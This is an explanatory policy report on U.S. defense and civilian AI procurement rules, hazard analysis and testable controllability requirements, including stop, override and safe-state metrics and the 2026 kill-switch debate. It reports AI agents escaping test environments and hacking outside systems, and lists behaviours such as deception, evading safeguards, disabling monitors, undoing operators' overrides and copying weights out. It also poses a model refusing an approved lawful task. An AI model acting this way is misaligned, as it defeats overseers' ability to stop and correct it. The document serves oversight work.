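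Meanwhile, military doctrine is moving toward less human involvement. The department's targeting principles, revised in April 2026, now envision AI initiating actions while people monitor it, according to a Bloomberg report carried in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The directive's wording could allow either arrangement, because the department decides what level of human judgment is appropriate.

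### The fiscal 2026 authorization act

Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which sets policy for the Defense Department, could eventually put AI terms into a very large number of defense contracts. It orders the department to develop a framework for the cybersecurity and physical security of the AI it acquires, and then write it into the DFARS, according to *CMMC For AI?* (Ferraro, 2026). The framework must also extend existing schemes such as the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors.

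The framework covers AI that the department acquires and everything used to develop it, including source code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behavior). It must address risks including deliberate tampering, accidental data exposure and data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data so that the model misclassifies things or carries a hidden flaw. The strictest requirements would apply to highly capable systems, which are the most likely to attract attackers.

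The duties would apply to any entity with a contract or agreement to develop, deploy, store or host such AI for the department. Unlike GSA's flowdown, they would cover a company that trains a model for the department but never handles government data. They would still not apply to the maker of a freely downloadable model if it had no agreement with the department.

Section 1513 is law, but contractors have nothing to comply with yet. The act sets no deadline for the framework or the DFARS changes. It required the department to plan its own timetable and give Congress a status update by June 16, 2026. The department does not appear to have published a framework since. Ferraro noted that the cybersecurity certification also began with an authorization act, for fiscal 2020, and that the department finalized it only in autumn 2025. At the same pace, AI sellers would face the section 1513 rules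 in about 2031, long after the models Congress had in mind have been replaced.

Section 1533 deals more directly with assessment, calling for a cross-functional team to be formed by June 1, 2026. The team is to write a common framework for assessing the department's AI models, covering their performance, testing, security and ethical use, by June 2027. If the team includes tests of whether a model stays within its assigned limits, contracting officers could copy them into specifications, so each program office wouldn't have to write its own.

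Section 1532 prohibits the Defense Department from using or acquiring certain AI, including systems from the Chinese company DeepSeek and its parent High Flyer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Because the ban depends on who made a system and where, it would not exclude an American model that ignores stop commands.

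### The October guidance on "unbiased" AI

On October 20, 2026, John Tenaglia, who heads the department's contracting policy, issued guidance to carry out OMB memo M-26-04 on truthful and neutral LLMs. As Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reported, the guidance has three attachments:

- a memorandum on which the office that needs the AI selects the transparency requirements for the purchase
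- solicitation text that tells vendors which documents to submit to show compliance
- contract text for the statement of work, the part of a contract that describes what the seller must do

Compliance with the underlying order and memo is mandatory, but officials may adapt the wording to the complexity and risk of each purchase. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the AI.

Sellers may have to provide their acceptable use policies, documentation on the model or system, resources for users and a way to report outputs that seem to break the principles. For riskier uses, officials may also ask about training, evaluations, content moderation and safeguards, according to MeriTalk. The answers could include useful safety evidence, such as evaluations of how often a model ignores instructions. But officials are asking in order to judge truthfulness and neutrality, so a seller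 could answer properly with evaluations of those alone.

The guidance accounts for resellers usually knowing less about a model than its developer does. According to an attachment Harper quoted, the amount and type of information will vary with the contractor's place in the supply chain. This is realistic, but the department may therefore accept weaker evidence for the same model when it buys through a reseller.

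When the department gives written notice of an output that appears to violate the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, but does not have to complete a repair in that time. The guidance treats compliance as a material contract requirement, so the department has contractual grounds to act if the contractor refuses to fix a violation. Three weeks seems reasonable for a dispute over whether a chatbot's account of a war was slanted, but it would be far too long if the spare-parts agent were canceling orders for helicopter rotors.

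The guidance arrived more than seven months after OMB's March 11, 2026 deadline for agencies to update their procurement procedures. MeriTalk found no separate deadline for the department to start using the new text.

### AI-written code and other software

The Department of War's Instruction 8430.01, *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), took effect on September 8, 2026. It applies to almost all software that the department develops, buys or operates, whatever the price, and probably affects more software than any other rule described here. Software in research and prototyping is exempt until it moves into acquisition or operational use.

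The instruction encourages using AI to write software and treats the resulting code as "unverified input". Developers remain accountable for the code, which must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code written by people. Reviewers must look for safety problems and logical errors as well as security flaws. When AI changes a function that is critical to security or safety, a person must review and approve the change.

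If a contractor uses an AI tool to rewrite the routine that halts the spare-parts agent, and the department classes that routine as safety-critical, someone has to read and approve the new code before it goes into the agent. This is a sensible process requirement, but a reviewer can approve a routine that doesn't work, and the instruction does not separately require a test of the stop function.

The project must also keep a record of the models, versions and significant datasets it used to generate or test software. If investigators later found a flaw in the halt routine, the record could help them find other code from the same model.

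Staff may enter the department's nonpublic code or documents into generative AI tools only if the department has approved the tools and they run on its own systems. The vendor of an approved tool must guarantee by contract that it will not use government data or prompts to train outside models. This requirement directly affects vendors of coding tools, because the department may not use a tool whose vendor refuses to sign.

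A short paragraph headed "Reliable AI" is more relevant to safety. For each AI-enabled capability, officials must determine the risks of its particular use, define measurable performance benchmarks, and verify before deployment that the results are satisfactory. They must then monitor the benchmarks while the system runs. These requirements are already in force and come close to a general duty to test AI. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) also lists them but focuses mostly on AI-written code.

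The paragraph has two weaknesses. It appears in a part of the instruction about AI in software development, so an official could argue that it covers only AI tools for writing software, although the words "each AI-enabled capability" suggest a broader reading. It also lets officials choose the benchmarks. For the spare-parts agent, one office might measure wrong orders, unauthorized purchases and the time it takes to stop, while another might measure only how many requests the agent handles per hour.

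The instruction also requires all software to come with machine-readable evidence of its components, the integrity of its build process and its security in order to run on the department's networks. The department must test software against minimum requirements that include software safety and the ability to roll back to an earlier state. Vendors must report critical or actively exploited vulnerabilities within a period set by the department's chief information officer. These rules suit conventional software well. For an AI model, a list of components can show that the department received the right version, but it is little help in predicting how that version will behave.

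The instruction also affects which contract rules apply, because it makes other transaction agreements one of the two default ways to solicit software under the department's preferred purchasing process. DFARS clauses do not automatically apply to these agreements. The statute behind section 1513 covers "agreements" as well as contracts, but the department plans to carry it out through the DFARS. Some of the most advanced AI could therefore fall outside the new clauses unless negotiators add equivalent terms. Officials can also request an exception to the instruction, which gives no criteria for granting one.

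### The Banks–Gillibrand bill

In October 2026, Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. The bill would give the secretary of defense 180 days after enactment to issue reporting rules for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). It also provides for voluntary guidance. Banks emphasized insider threats and the theft of American technology, while Gillibrand warned that the Pentagon was deploying powerful AI without commonsense guardrails.

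The bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department, subject to other conditions. In 2025 the department announced contracts with four leading AI companies, each worth up to $200 million. All four would meet that threshold if it is based on a contract's maximum value, but some might not if it is based on money actually spent. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks. Anthropic, which is in a dispute with the department over limits on military use of its models, was not among them.

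A dollar threshold keeps small companies out of a demanding reporting system, but it is a poor measure of danger. A startup with a $20 million contract for software that guides armed drones would not have to file reports, while a company selling $150 million worth of chatbots for office work would.

Companies above the threshold would have to report on:

- their policies, practices and security measures for their models
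- who has access to model weights and training
- suspected material incidents that affect the technology's security, integrity or availability
- unauthorized access, theft or sabotage involving data or models
- past cases in which a model evaded safeguards, acted autonomously without a prompt or showed other "concerning" behavior

Through the behavior reports, the department would learn of incidents that the binding rules don't cover, such as a model disabling a monitoring tool during a company's internal test, with no outsider involved and no government data leaked. If the model behind the spare-parts agent had placed orders without permission before, that would be among the most useful things a buyer could know. But under the bill, companies would report only what they have observed, and Vincent describes no duty to test for such behavior. A company that tests its models thoroughly will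 therefore have more to report than one that hardly tests them, and officials could easily wrongly conclude that its models are more dangerous.

Companies would also have to certify at least every 90 days that the information they submitted was still accurate and complete. This self-attestation would mainly help keep the department's records current.

The bill would give a company 72 hours after discovery to report a national security incident, such as the theft of model weights. The company would have seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behavior, counted from when it discovers that the issue is material. If it spent two months investigating an odd result before concluding that the result was material, the seven days would begin only then.

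### Gillibrand's earlier bill

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), a separate bill that Gillibrand introduced on June 2 as S. 4656, handles the seven-day deadline better. The seven days would begin when a company discovers a behavior that the department's guidance lists or that a reasonable person would consider likely to be material, so a company could not delay the report by postponing its own conclusion.

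The earlier bill has no dollar threshold. It would cover any company that provides a frontier model, meaning one that the secretary designates as significant for national security, and would require a reporting clause in new and existing contracts. Its list of reportable behaviors is more specific and includes deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorized autonomous action and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of a system. Companies would also have to report new capabilities, such as the ability to help with chemical or biological weapons.

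The bill goes further than reporting. For "high-consequence" uses, which include support for lethal targeting and some cyber operations, the department could not deploy AI until an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs had approved it in writing. That official would have to ensure that the department had completed certain work beforehand:

- realistic testing, with adversarial conditions where feasible
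- documentation of intended uses, known limitations and failure modes
- clear procedures for operators to override or terminate the system
- fallback measures in case the system fails or behaves abnormally
- logs good enough for an investigation, and monitoring after deployment

The people accountable for the system would also need the "practical ability" to pause or shut it down, a stronger requirement than GSA's "commercially reasonable means", which a slow pause control might satisfy. The duty would fall on the department, but officials could hardly certify the system unless the seller had built the controls and supplied the test results.

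The bill would also narrow what kinds of autonomous weapons are permitted. Directive 3000.09 exempts certain defensive systems from senior review and lets the department field other autonomous weapons after that review. The bill would let the department buy or use only the kinds on a similar list, and the secretary would have to certify each one. This makes the bill much harder to pass than a reporting rule, which may explain why the October bill left most of it out.

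### The fiscal 2027 authorization bills

Bills like these seldom pass on their own and are most likely to become law as part of the annual authorization act. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions on AI and autonomous weapons in its fiscal 2027 version of the act, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Banks has also described insider-threat reporting by AI contractors as part of the authorization bill, according to Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*. If the final act contains that language, the October bill may not need a separate vote.

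Section 917 of the committee's version would authorize a new military command for robotic and autonomous systems, with its own budget line and the authority to run operational tests. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, only the Senate version contained this provision in October. Combining budget and testing authority in one command could shorten the time between a failed test and a fix. But the command would also judge whether the systems it is responsible for fielding work, a conflict of interest that independent testing is meant to prevent.

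In the House, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas offered an amendment in June on insider threats at AI contractors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would require the department to issue guidance within 180 days on measures such as personnel vetting, access controls and anomaly detection, and to assess the risks within a year. The amendment has no dollar threshold, but it explicitly does not require contractors to adopt any of the guidance. It would also give the department no new right to refuse an unsafe system.

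It is uncertain which of these provisions, if any, the final act will include. As of December 2026, contractors should treat them all as proposals.

### Where security stands in for safety

Security rules protect a system from people who want to steal, corrupt or break into it. Safety also covers harm that the system causes when nobody has attacked it. Suppose the spare-parts agent runs on an American model with clean training data and well-guarded weights, and only authorized staff can use it. It then misreads an inventory code and cancels every order for brake assemblies. The agent would comply with the ban in section 1532, and none of the risks that section 1513 names would have occurred.

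The same substitution appears in the rules for coding tools. Instruction 8430.01 allows the department to use an AI tool for its proprietary software only if the developer followed the cybersecurity requirements in the Department of Defense's *AI Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide*, which adapts an existing security process to AI. A tool could meet those requirements and still write faulty code more often than its competitors. The security approval doesn't measure those faults, so the department has to catch them in review.

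Security requirements contribute to safety. Strict permissions would prevent the spare-parts agent from touching payroll, even if it badly misread an inventory code. Proof that nobody has altered the software means that earlier test results apply to the version in use. Security also has established standards and people trained to check compliance with them, which is probably why Congress started there. No comparably mature standard exists for whether an agent stays within its instructions.

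A program office can act now, because the "Reliable AI" paragraph already tells officials to set benchmarks for each AI-enabled capability and verify them before deployment. Officials could require the spare-parts agent to stop within five seconds, never cancel an order above a set value without approval, and restore any order it cancels by mistake.

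## Writing safety and controllability as requirements that can be tested

A contract requirement that "the agent shall be safe" is too vague for the seller to build to or the government to test. To set a testable limit, such as five seconds, someone has to do a hazard analysis, which means working out what could go wrong, how bad it would be and which control should prevent it. The military has a standard method for this, and a civilian agency could borrow most of it.

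Suppose the agency gives the hypothetical benefits agent a bigger job, so that it processes routine claims as well as address changes. The analysis starts with the operating envelope, because a hazard on one kind of claim may not exist on another. The envelope could read:

- tasks: renewal claims for one program, and address changes, with a caseworker deciding any claim that the agent would deny
- users: claimants who file through the agency's website, and the staff who supervise the agent
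- data: typed forms in English
- permissions: open the file of the claimant who filed, change the address or claim status, and send one of twelve standard letters
- surroundings: up to 2,000 claims a day, with a supervisor on duty

A handwritten claim in Spanish is outside this envelope, so the agent should pass it to staff. Tests on typed English forms don't show what would happen if the agent failed to do so.

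### Hazards, severity and likelihood

Defense programs use *MIL-STD-882E*, the Department of Defense's standard practice for finding hazards and reducing their risks. A hazard is a condition that could lead to death, injury, damage or loss.

The current edition of MIL-STD-882 appears to be Revision E with Change 1, which AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety* dates to September 27, 2023. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP*, a safety supplement from May 2026, still cites 882E. A 2024 briefing at NDIA, a defense industry association, reported 62 gaps in the standard and described a Revision F that would follow if officials approved it, but that revision doesn't seem to have come out.

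A contracting officer who cites MIL-STD-882E should also name the tasks the seller must perform. If the contract names none, only the definitions and general requirements in Sections 3 and 4 are mandatory, according to EverySpec's *MIL-STD-882 Rev. E*. The optional tasks cover management, analysis, evaluation and verification.

Under the standard, a team lists the hazards and rates each one's severity. A catastrophic hazard could kill someone, cause a permanent total disability or cost at least $10 million. The lower categories are critical, marginal and negligible, and a loss of less than $100,000 counts as negligible. The team also rates probability, from "frequent" down to "improbable", with a separate level for eliminated hazards. A matrix then converts each pair of ratings into a high, serious, medium or low risk.

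The military's severity scale is a poor fit for a benefits agency. If the agent wrongly ended payments of $500 a month to 4,000 people, the $2 million lost in the first month would count as critical. But if it ended one person's payment and she lost her apartment, the loss would probably count as negligible. The standard allows programs to use other definitions with formal approval, and a benefits agency should write its own, perhaps treating any claimant's missed payment as at least a marginal loss.

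Each hazard then needs a control. The standard ranks controls from most to least preferred: designing the hazard out, changing the design to reduce the risk, adding a safety device, adding a warning, and relying on procedures and training. For the benefits agent, withholding access to bank details is a much better control than telling staff to watch for changes to them.

The standard gives less help with choosing a particular control for a particular risk. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) makes this criticism and recommends borrowing from the car industry's safety standard. An agency buying an AI agent would have to fill in the details itself, as in this partial list:

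| Hazard | Severity on the agency's scale | Control | Measurable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment goes to the wrong bank account | Critical | Agent has no access to bank details | No test account can reach the bank records |
| Agent wrongly denies many claims | Critical | Caseworker decides every denial | No denial takes effect without a caseworker's approval |
| Agent opens or changes the wrong person's file | Marginal | Permissions, plus checks on each task | Out-of-scope actions in at most 1 in 1,000 tasks |
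| Agent keeps working after staff notice a fault | Critical | Stop command | Stops within five seconds in at least 99% of trials |
| Letter gives the wrong appeal deadline | Marginal | Ordinary software calculates the date | Every date matches the calculation |

Only two of these limits depend heavily on the AI model. Ordinary software can enforce the others, and an engineer can check them in the usual ways. It therefore makes sense for the agency to sort the hazards before negotiating any error rate, since it may be able to control the worst ones without relying on the model at all.

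### Rating software by its control over a hazard

Under MIL-STD-882E, the team rates how much control software has over a hazard rather than relying on probability alone, because engineers can seldom estimate from past data how often a software function will fail. The rating categories assume software that runs hardware, such as a brake or a missile launcher, so the benefits examples below adapt them.

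| Category | What the software can do | A matching benefits agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Act with no chance for anyone to detect and prevent the harm | Changes records at once |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Act, but leave time for an independent safeguard to intervene | Changes wait overnight while separate software checks them |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issue a command that someone else must complete, with several independent safeguards | Caseworker approves each change after separate checks |
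| 4. Influential | Give information to a person who decides | Summarizes the file for a caseworker |
| 5. No safety impact | Nothing that affects a hazard | Formats monthly statistics |

The team combines this category with the severity of the hazard to decide how much analysis and testing the software needs. Autonomous software with a critical hazard needs the most thorough work, in which the team analyzes the requirements, architecture, design and code, then tests in depth for safety. If the same software only influences a person's decision, safety-specific testing is enough.

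This scheme has a gap when the software contains a learned model, because engineers can read the code that connects the model to the agency's records but not the rules learned from data. A seller could complete every analysis required for category 1 and still know less about the agent than the standard assumes.

The practical solution is usually to give the model less control. An overnight delay with an independent check moves the benefits agent from category 1 to category 2, however good the model is. Adding a caseworker formally moves it to category 4, but this is a further improvement only if the caseworker catches the errors.

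### Why learned behavior resists failure probabilities

The maker of a hydraulic pump may have records on thousands of nearly identical pumps. Most wear out at rates the maker has measured, and one pump's failure usually has little to do with another's. An engineer can use those records to estimate how often the next pump will fail.

A model's errors are different because they depend on its inputs. Suppose the benefits agent acts on the wrong file in 1 in 1,000 tasks. If people with two surnames filed 2% of the claims, the agent could have that average while making errors on 1 in 20 of their claims and none of the others. If the agency then opened the program in a region where two surnames are common, the overall error rate would rise.

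Copies of the same model also tend to fail together, often by misreading the same form in the same way. If an agency has a second copy check the first one's work, it can't multiply two error rates of 1 in 1,000 to get a joint failure rate of one in a million, because that calculation requires the errors to be independent. A separate rule in ordinary software, such as one that rejects any change to a file whose number doesn't match the claim, is probably a better second check.

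People also adapt to the system. Once claimants learn that a certain phrase gets claims approved, more of them will use it, so last year's error rate may not predict this year's well.

An error rate is still useful, but it applies to a particular mix of claims, and the contract should state that mix. The agency can also set separate limits for groups it has reason to worry about, so that a good average can't hide a bad result for one of them.

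### The parts of controllability

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is reasonable for a company's risk policy, but a contract needs to break it into parts that a tester can measure separately.

| Part | Metric | A likely way of failing |
|---|---|---|
| Staying within authorized scope | Share of tasks with any action outside the written permissions | Agent has permission to open every file and opens one unrelated to the claim |
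| Obeying a stop command | Share of trials in which all action ends within the time limit | Another system goes on processing the agent's earlier instructions |
| Override | Share of staff corrections still in place a day later | Agent reviews the file again and restores its own answer |
| Reversal | Share of changes that staff fully undo within a set time | Staff restore the record, but the letter has already gone out |
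| Falling back to a safe state | Share of simulated faults after which the agent makes no changes and hands over its open cases | Agent keeps retrying, or leaves a claim half finished |
| Operator able to intervene | Share of planted errors that operators catch before they take effect | The alert arrives after the change, or staff approve everything |

The incidents of 2026 explain much of the interest in the scope of these requirements. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a restricted test environment and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to LawAI (2026), a legal research institute. LawAI reports that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures. A model Meta was developing hacked an outside system after a testing company misconfigured the test, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its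 new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that technology companies were pitching ideas so that federal contracts would continue.

These cases are weak evidence about an ordinary benefits agent. According to Gulf News' *AI's kill switch*, the OpenAI models were research models with reduced safeguards, and the company says customer data was unaffected. But a buyer could fairly ask any seller how often its models have acted out of scope. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office listed that question among those OpenAI had not answered, along with how many such events it had disclosed. An agency would also need to know how many tasks the models performed, because ten violations in a hundred tasks are much worse than ten in a million.

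**Stopping.** A stop requirement has to identify what must stop. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that gives the model instructions, memory and tools. University of Florida law professor Thinh Nguyen pointed out in USA Today's *AI 'kill switch' could shut internet* that a harness cut off from one model can switch to another and keep running. The requirement for the benefits agent should therefore cover the harness and its access to agency records. Such a stop is quite feasible when the seller runs the agent in a known place. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organization, told the newspaper that a stop at the level of one building or data center "could be trivially easy".

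The five-second limit may be harder to meet than it looks. In early September, Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reported that OpenAI had told lawmakers its engineers were still developing automated shutdown capabilities. By November the company had a central system that can stop a research job within 35 seconds, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). OpenAI is trying to bring that delay close to zero. The figure is the company's own and covers its internal research, so it doesn't show how quickly a product for a benefits agency could stop. It still suggests that an agency should ask sellers for measured stop times before it writes five seconds into a solicitation. A seller whose model provider is slow could still comply by using its own software to cut off the agent's access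 to records.

How much of the system a stop control halts also matters. A supervisor who can only stop everything at once will hesitate to use the control, particularly on the day before benefits are due. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) described a product that lets an operator halt a single request, session or agent, or an entire company account.

**Override and reversal.** A supervisor overrides the agent by replacing its decision on one case while the agent continues with the others. The tester should check later that the supervisor's decision still stands, because the agent could undo it.

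Reversal deals with actions the agent has already taken. As Gulf News noted, stopping an agent may not cancel a payment instruction it has already sent, and it doesn't correct records the agent has changed. An agency can restore an address from a backup, but it can't unsend a letter telling someone their benefits have ended. For irreversible actions, the requirement should call for a delay or an approval beforehand.

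**Safe state.** Industry has long used safe states. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cited the safety systems that halt a refinery or chemical plant when they detect dangerous conditions. A benefits agent also needs a safe state, but switching it off with 900 renewals in its queue could cause some claimants to miss a payment. A better safe state would continue existing benefits, freeze new changes and give staff a list of the open cases.

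An operator needs information and time. The contract can require the agent to show which document it relied on, which field it is about to change and the field's old value. It can also require a delay before the change takes effect. A sensible default is for the agent to pause if nobody reviews an alert within a set time, so that it stops when staff are too busy to decide. That time limit has to be short for a benefits agent that changes records every second.

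### How well people catch AI errors

A requirement for a "human in the loop" may achieve less than agencies expect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the rates were about 80% and 20%.

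*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) describes an older experiment that supports the same conclusion. Students performed a simulated flight task, some with an automated aid that occasionally missed an event. Students without the aid responded correctly to about 97% of the events it missed, while students with the aid responded correctly to only about 59%, even though the instruments showed everything they needed.

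In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people are largely unable to perform the oversight that such policies assign to them. He also warned that a human reviewer can make a faulty algorithm look legitimate.

None of this work tested caseworkers supervising a modern AI agent. With clear rules and a document to compare, caseworkers might do better than the people in these studies. They might also do worse, because a good agent could go hundreds of cases without an error, making it hard to stay alert, whereas the radiologists saw wrong suggestions fairly often. To find out, an agency has to plant errors in the normal flow of work and count how many the staff catch.

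Either the seller or the agency could be responsible for a bad result on such a test, because the seller controls the display and the delay while the agency decides how many cases each person reviews. A caseworker with 400 approvals in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, even without breaks. No seller should have to guarantee a catch rate under those conditions, so the contract should specify the workload as well as the rate. It could fairly require, for example, that trained staff who review 15 cases an hour catch at least 90% of planted errors.

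### Two requirements for the benefits agent

Once the agency has analyzed the hazards, its contracting officer could write these requirements:

> The agent shall take an out-of-scope action in no more than 1 in 1,000 tasks, demonstrated at 95% confidence.

> The agent shall stop within five seconds of a stop command in at least 99% of trials, demonstrated at 95% confidence.

Nearly every word in them could start an argument, so the contract should define the terms.

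A **task** is one claim or address change, from the moment the agent receives it until the agent completes it or hands it to staff. A task with ten violations counts once. This keeps the count simple but hides how much damage one bad task did, so the seller should also report the total number of violations.

An **out-of-scope action** is any action that the written permissions do not allow for that task. Opening a neighbor's file is out of scope even if the agent's account has access to it. A mistake within scope, such as entering the wrong house number in the right file, is an accuracy error and needs its own limit. The parties also have to decide how to treat attempts that a safeguard blocks. Counting only completed actions measures the whole system, including its safeguards, which is what affects claimants. But frequent blocked attempts would be a warning that the agency depends on a single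 safeguard, so it should receive those figures too.

Whether the limit of 1 in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the workload and the type of violation. At 2,000 claims a day, the agent could act out of scope on an average of two tasks a day and still comply. That may be tolerable if the typical violation is opening an extra file and the agency can trace it. It would be intolerable for payments to the wrong account, so the hazard list addresses those by denying access.

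A **stop command** is an instruction from an authorized user to cease all action. The stopping time runs from when the user presses the button to when the last change reaches any connected system, according to that system's own records and not the agent's. If the seller started timing when the agent received the command, the measurement would omit network delay, which could be as long as a minute.

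A **trial** is one test of the stop command, run while the agent is working because an idle agent will pass every time. Testers should issue the command at random moments, including halfway through a batch and at the busiest time of day.

The agency should base the **five-second** limit on how much harm it can repair. If the agent changes two records a second, it could make about ten more changes after the command to stop, which a clerk could check by hand in a morning. A delay of 35 seconds would allow 70. The requirement also allows **1%** of trials to fail without limiting how badly, so the agent could take six seconds to stop in those trials or never stop at all. The agency could require the agent to stop within 30 seconds in every trial and keep its own means of disabling the agent's account.

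Finally, **95% confidence** describes the test rather than the agent. The parties choose the number of test tasks and the number of failures allowed so that an agent whose true rate is worse than the limit would pass at most 5% of the time. This doesn't mean a passing agent has a 95% chance of meeting the limit, because that chance also depends on how common it is for such agents to meet it.

The word "demonstrated" puts the burden of proof on the seller. Even with no failures, the seller would need about 3,000 tasks to show compliance with the scope requirement and about 300 trials for the stop requirement. Under a weaker clause, the agent might pass unless the test proved that it exceeded the limit, so the seller would benefit from running as few tests as possible.

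### The dispute over mandatory shutdown controls

An agency can put a stop requirement in its own contract without much controversy. The argument in late 2026 was about whether the law should require AI developers to maintain shutdown controls for their models, whoever the customer is.

OpenAI backed a requirement for "effective shutdown controls" in an October 20 letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company had already called for mandatory national safety rules in September, in a post by its global affairs chief titled *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026).

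According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI argued in its letter that no universal kill switch exists for all AI systems. Depending on the situation, the right response might be to halt a model's training, isolate an agent, withdraw its tools or network access, or suspend a service. OpenAI wanted to divide the duties among developers, computing providers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each controls. It also noted that a developer can't always shut down independent copies of a model that anyone can download.

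This division of duties would suit federal contracts. A reseller can promise to cut the benefits agent's access to records, but not to suspend a model that another company runs. The contract should assign each stop function to a company that can perform it, and if no company can, the agency should know that before it buys.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil liberties nonprofit, took the opposite side. In a November 4 paper, CDT's Miranda Bogen called technical kill switches redundant, Broadband Breakfast reported. The objection has some force if operators can already stop a system in other ways, such as by cutting its power or network connection or revoking its credentials. A law requiring a special switch as well could produce a device that passes inspection but adds little. The objection is weaker for a contract, because the agency needs to know that at least one of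 the existing methods works within five seconds, and a performance requirement lets the seller choose the method.

Others worry that the switch itself could cause harm. An opinion piece in CyberScoop argued that mandated controls could create new systemic vulnerabilities, and compared them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government plan for encryption with built-in official access. It called instead for mandatory adversarial testing, stronger security rules and clear liability. Contracts carry the same risk on a smaller scale. For example, anyone who stole a supervisor's password could halt the benefits agent on payment day. The agency can reduce this risk by protecting the stop command and testing how quickly work resumes, but some risk will remain as long as the control exists.

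UA.News' *Anthropic proposes courts block dangerous AI models* reports that Anthropic opposed requiring switches that would shut a system down completely. The company preferred a "circuit breaker" that would stop one agent or cut off one client. It also proposed letting the state attorney general ask a court to suspend a model when independent evaluators confirm a catastrophic risk. OpenAI and Anthropic both want controls that can act on a single agent, so they seem to differ less on the technical controls than on who should be able to order a halt.

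California's own recommendations followed on November 16. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that they would let state officials order an immediate halt to a model that poses an imminent catastrophic threat, using the least restrictive measure that removes the danger, but that they are not binding and need legislation. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they can shut models down in an emergency. This recommendation is more useful for writing contracts. A company that had already produced such a demonstration for California could offer it to a federal buyer, although the demonstration would not show how fast a particular agent stops.

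The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in Congress, would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut off their most powerful systems. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who introduced it with Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas, described a shutdown order as a last resort. The bill would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from them, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, on Lieu's website. Defying an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A small company selling the benefits agent would fall below the bill's thresholds, even if the agent used a model from a company above them.

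The Stop Rogue AI Act, introduced on September 15, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards and guidelines for controlling AI agents, according to ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*. Contracting officers could then cite a common test for stopping an agent, much as they cite MIL-STD-882E for hazards.

Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that the proposals leave unclear who would trigger a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Those questions are hard to answer in a law that covers every use of a model, but a contract for one benefits agent can answer them in a page. It can name the supervisors who may stop the agent, list the connections that must close, and let the supervisors act on any suspected error without proving a fault.

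But a contract can't stop someone else from switching off the model. If federal or state officials ordered a halt to the model behind the benefits agent, every customer would lose the model at once, and the agency would lose its claims processing. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that such a loss could disrupt workflows overnight. The agency should therefore test its fallback with the model unavailable and check that staff can still pay the day's most urgent claims by hand.

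## Whose instructions the system must follow

An agent's response to a stop command is fairly easy to score because everyone agrees on what the agent should do. Responses to other instructions are harder to score because "controllable" in a contract can mean that the government can make the system do any lawful task, or that the system stays within safety limits even when a user asks it to exceed them. These meanings conflict when the system refuses an official's lawful instruction.

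Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a model to combine purchase records, location data and social media posts on 200,000 Americans and list everyone who attended a protest. The agency obtained every record legally and its lawyers approved the request, but the model refuses. A tester counting completed lawful tasks would record a failure, while one counting violations of safety limits would record a success. Both testers have the same log, so more testing won't settle which result is right, and the contract has to specify whether the model should comply with such requests.

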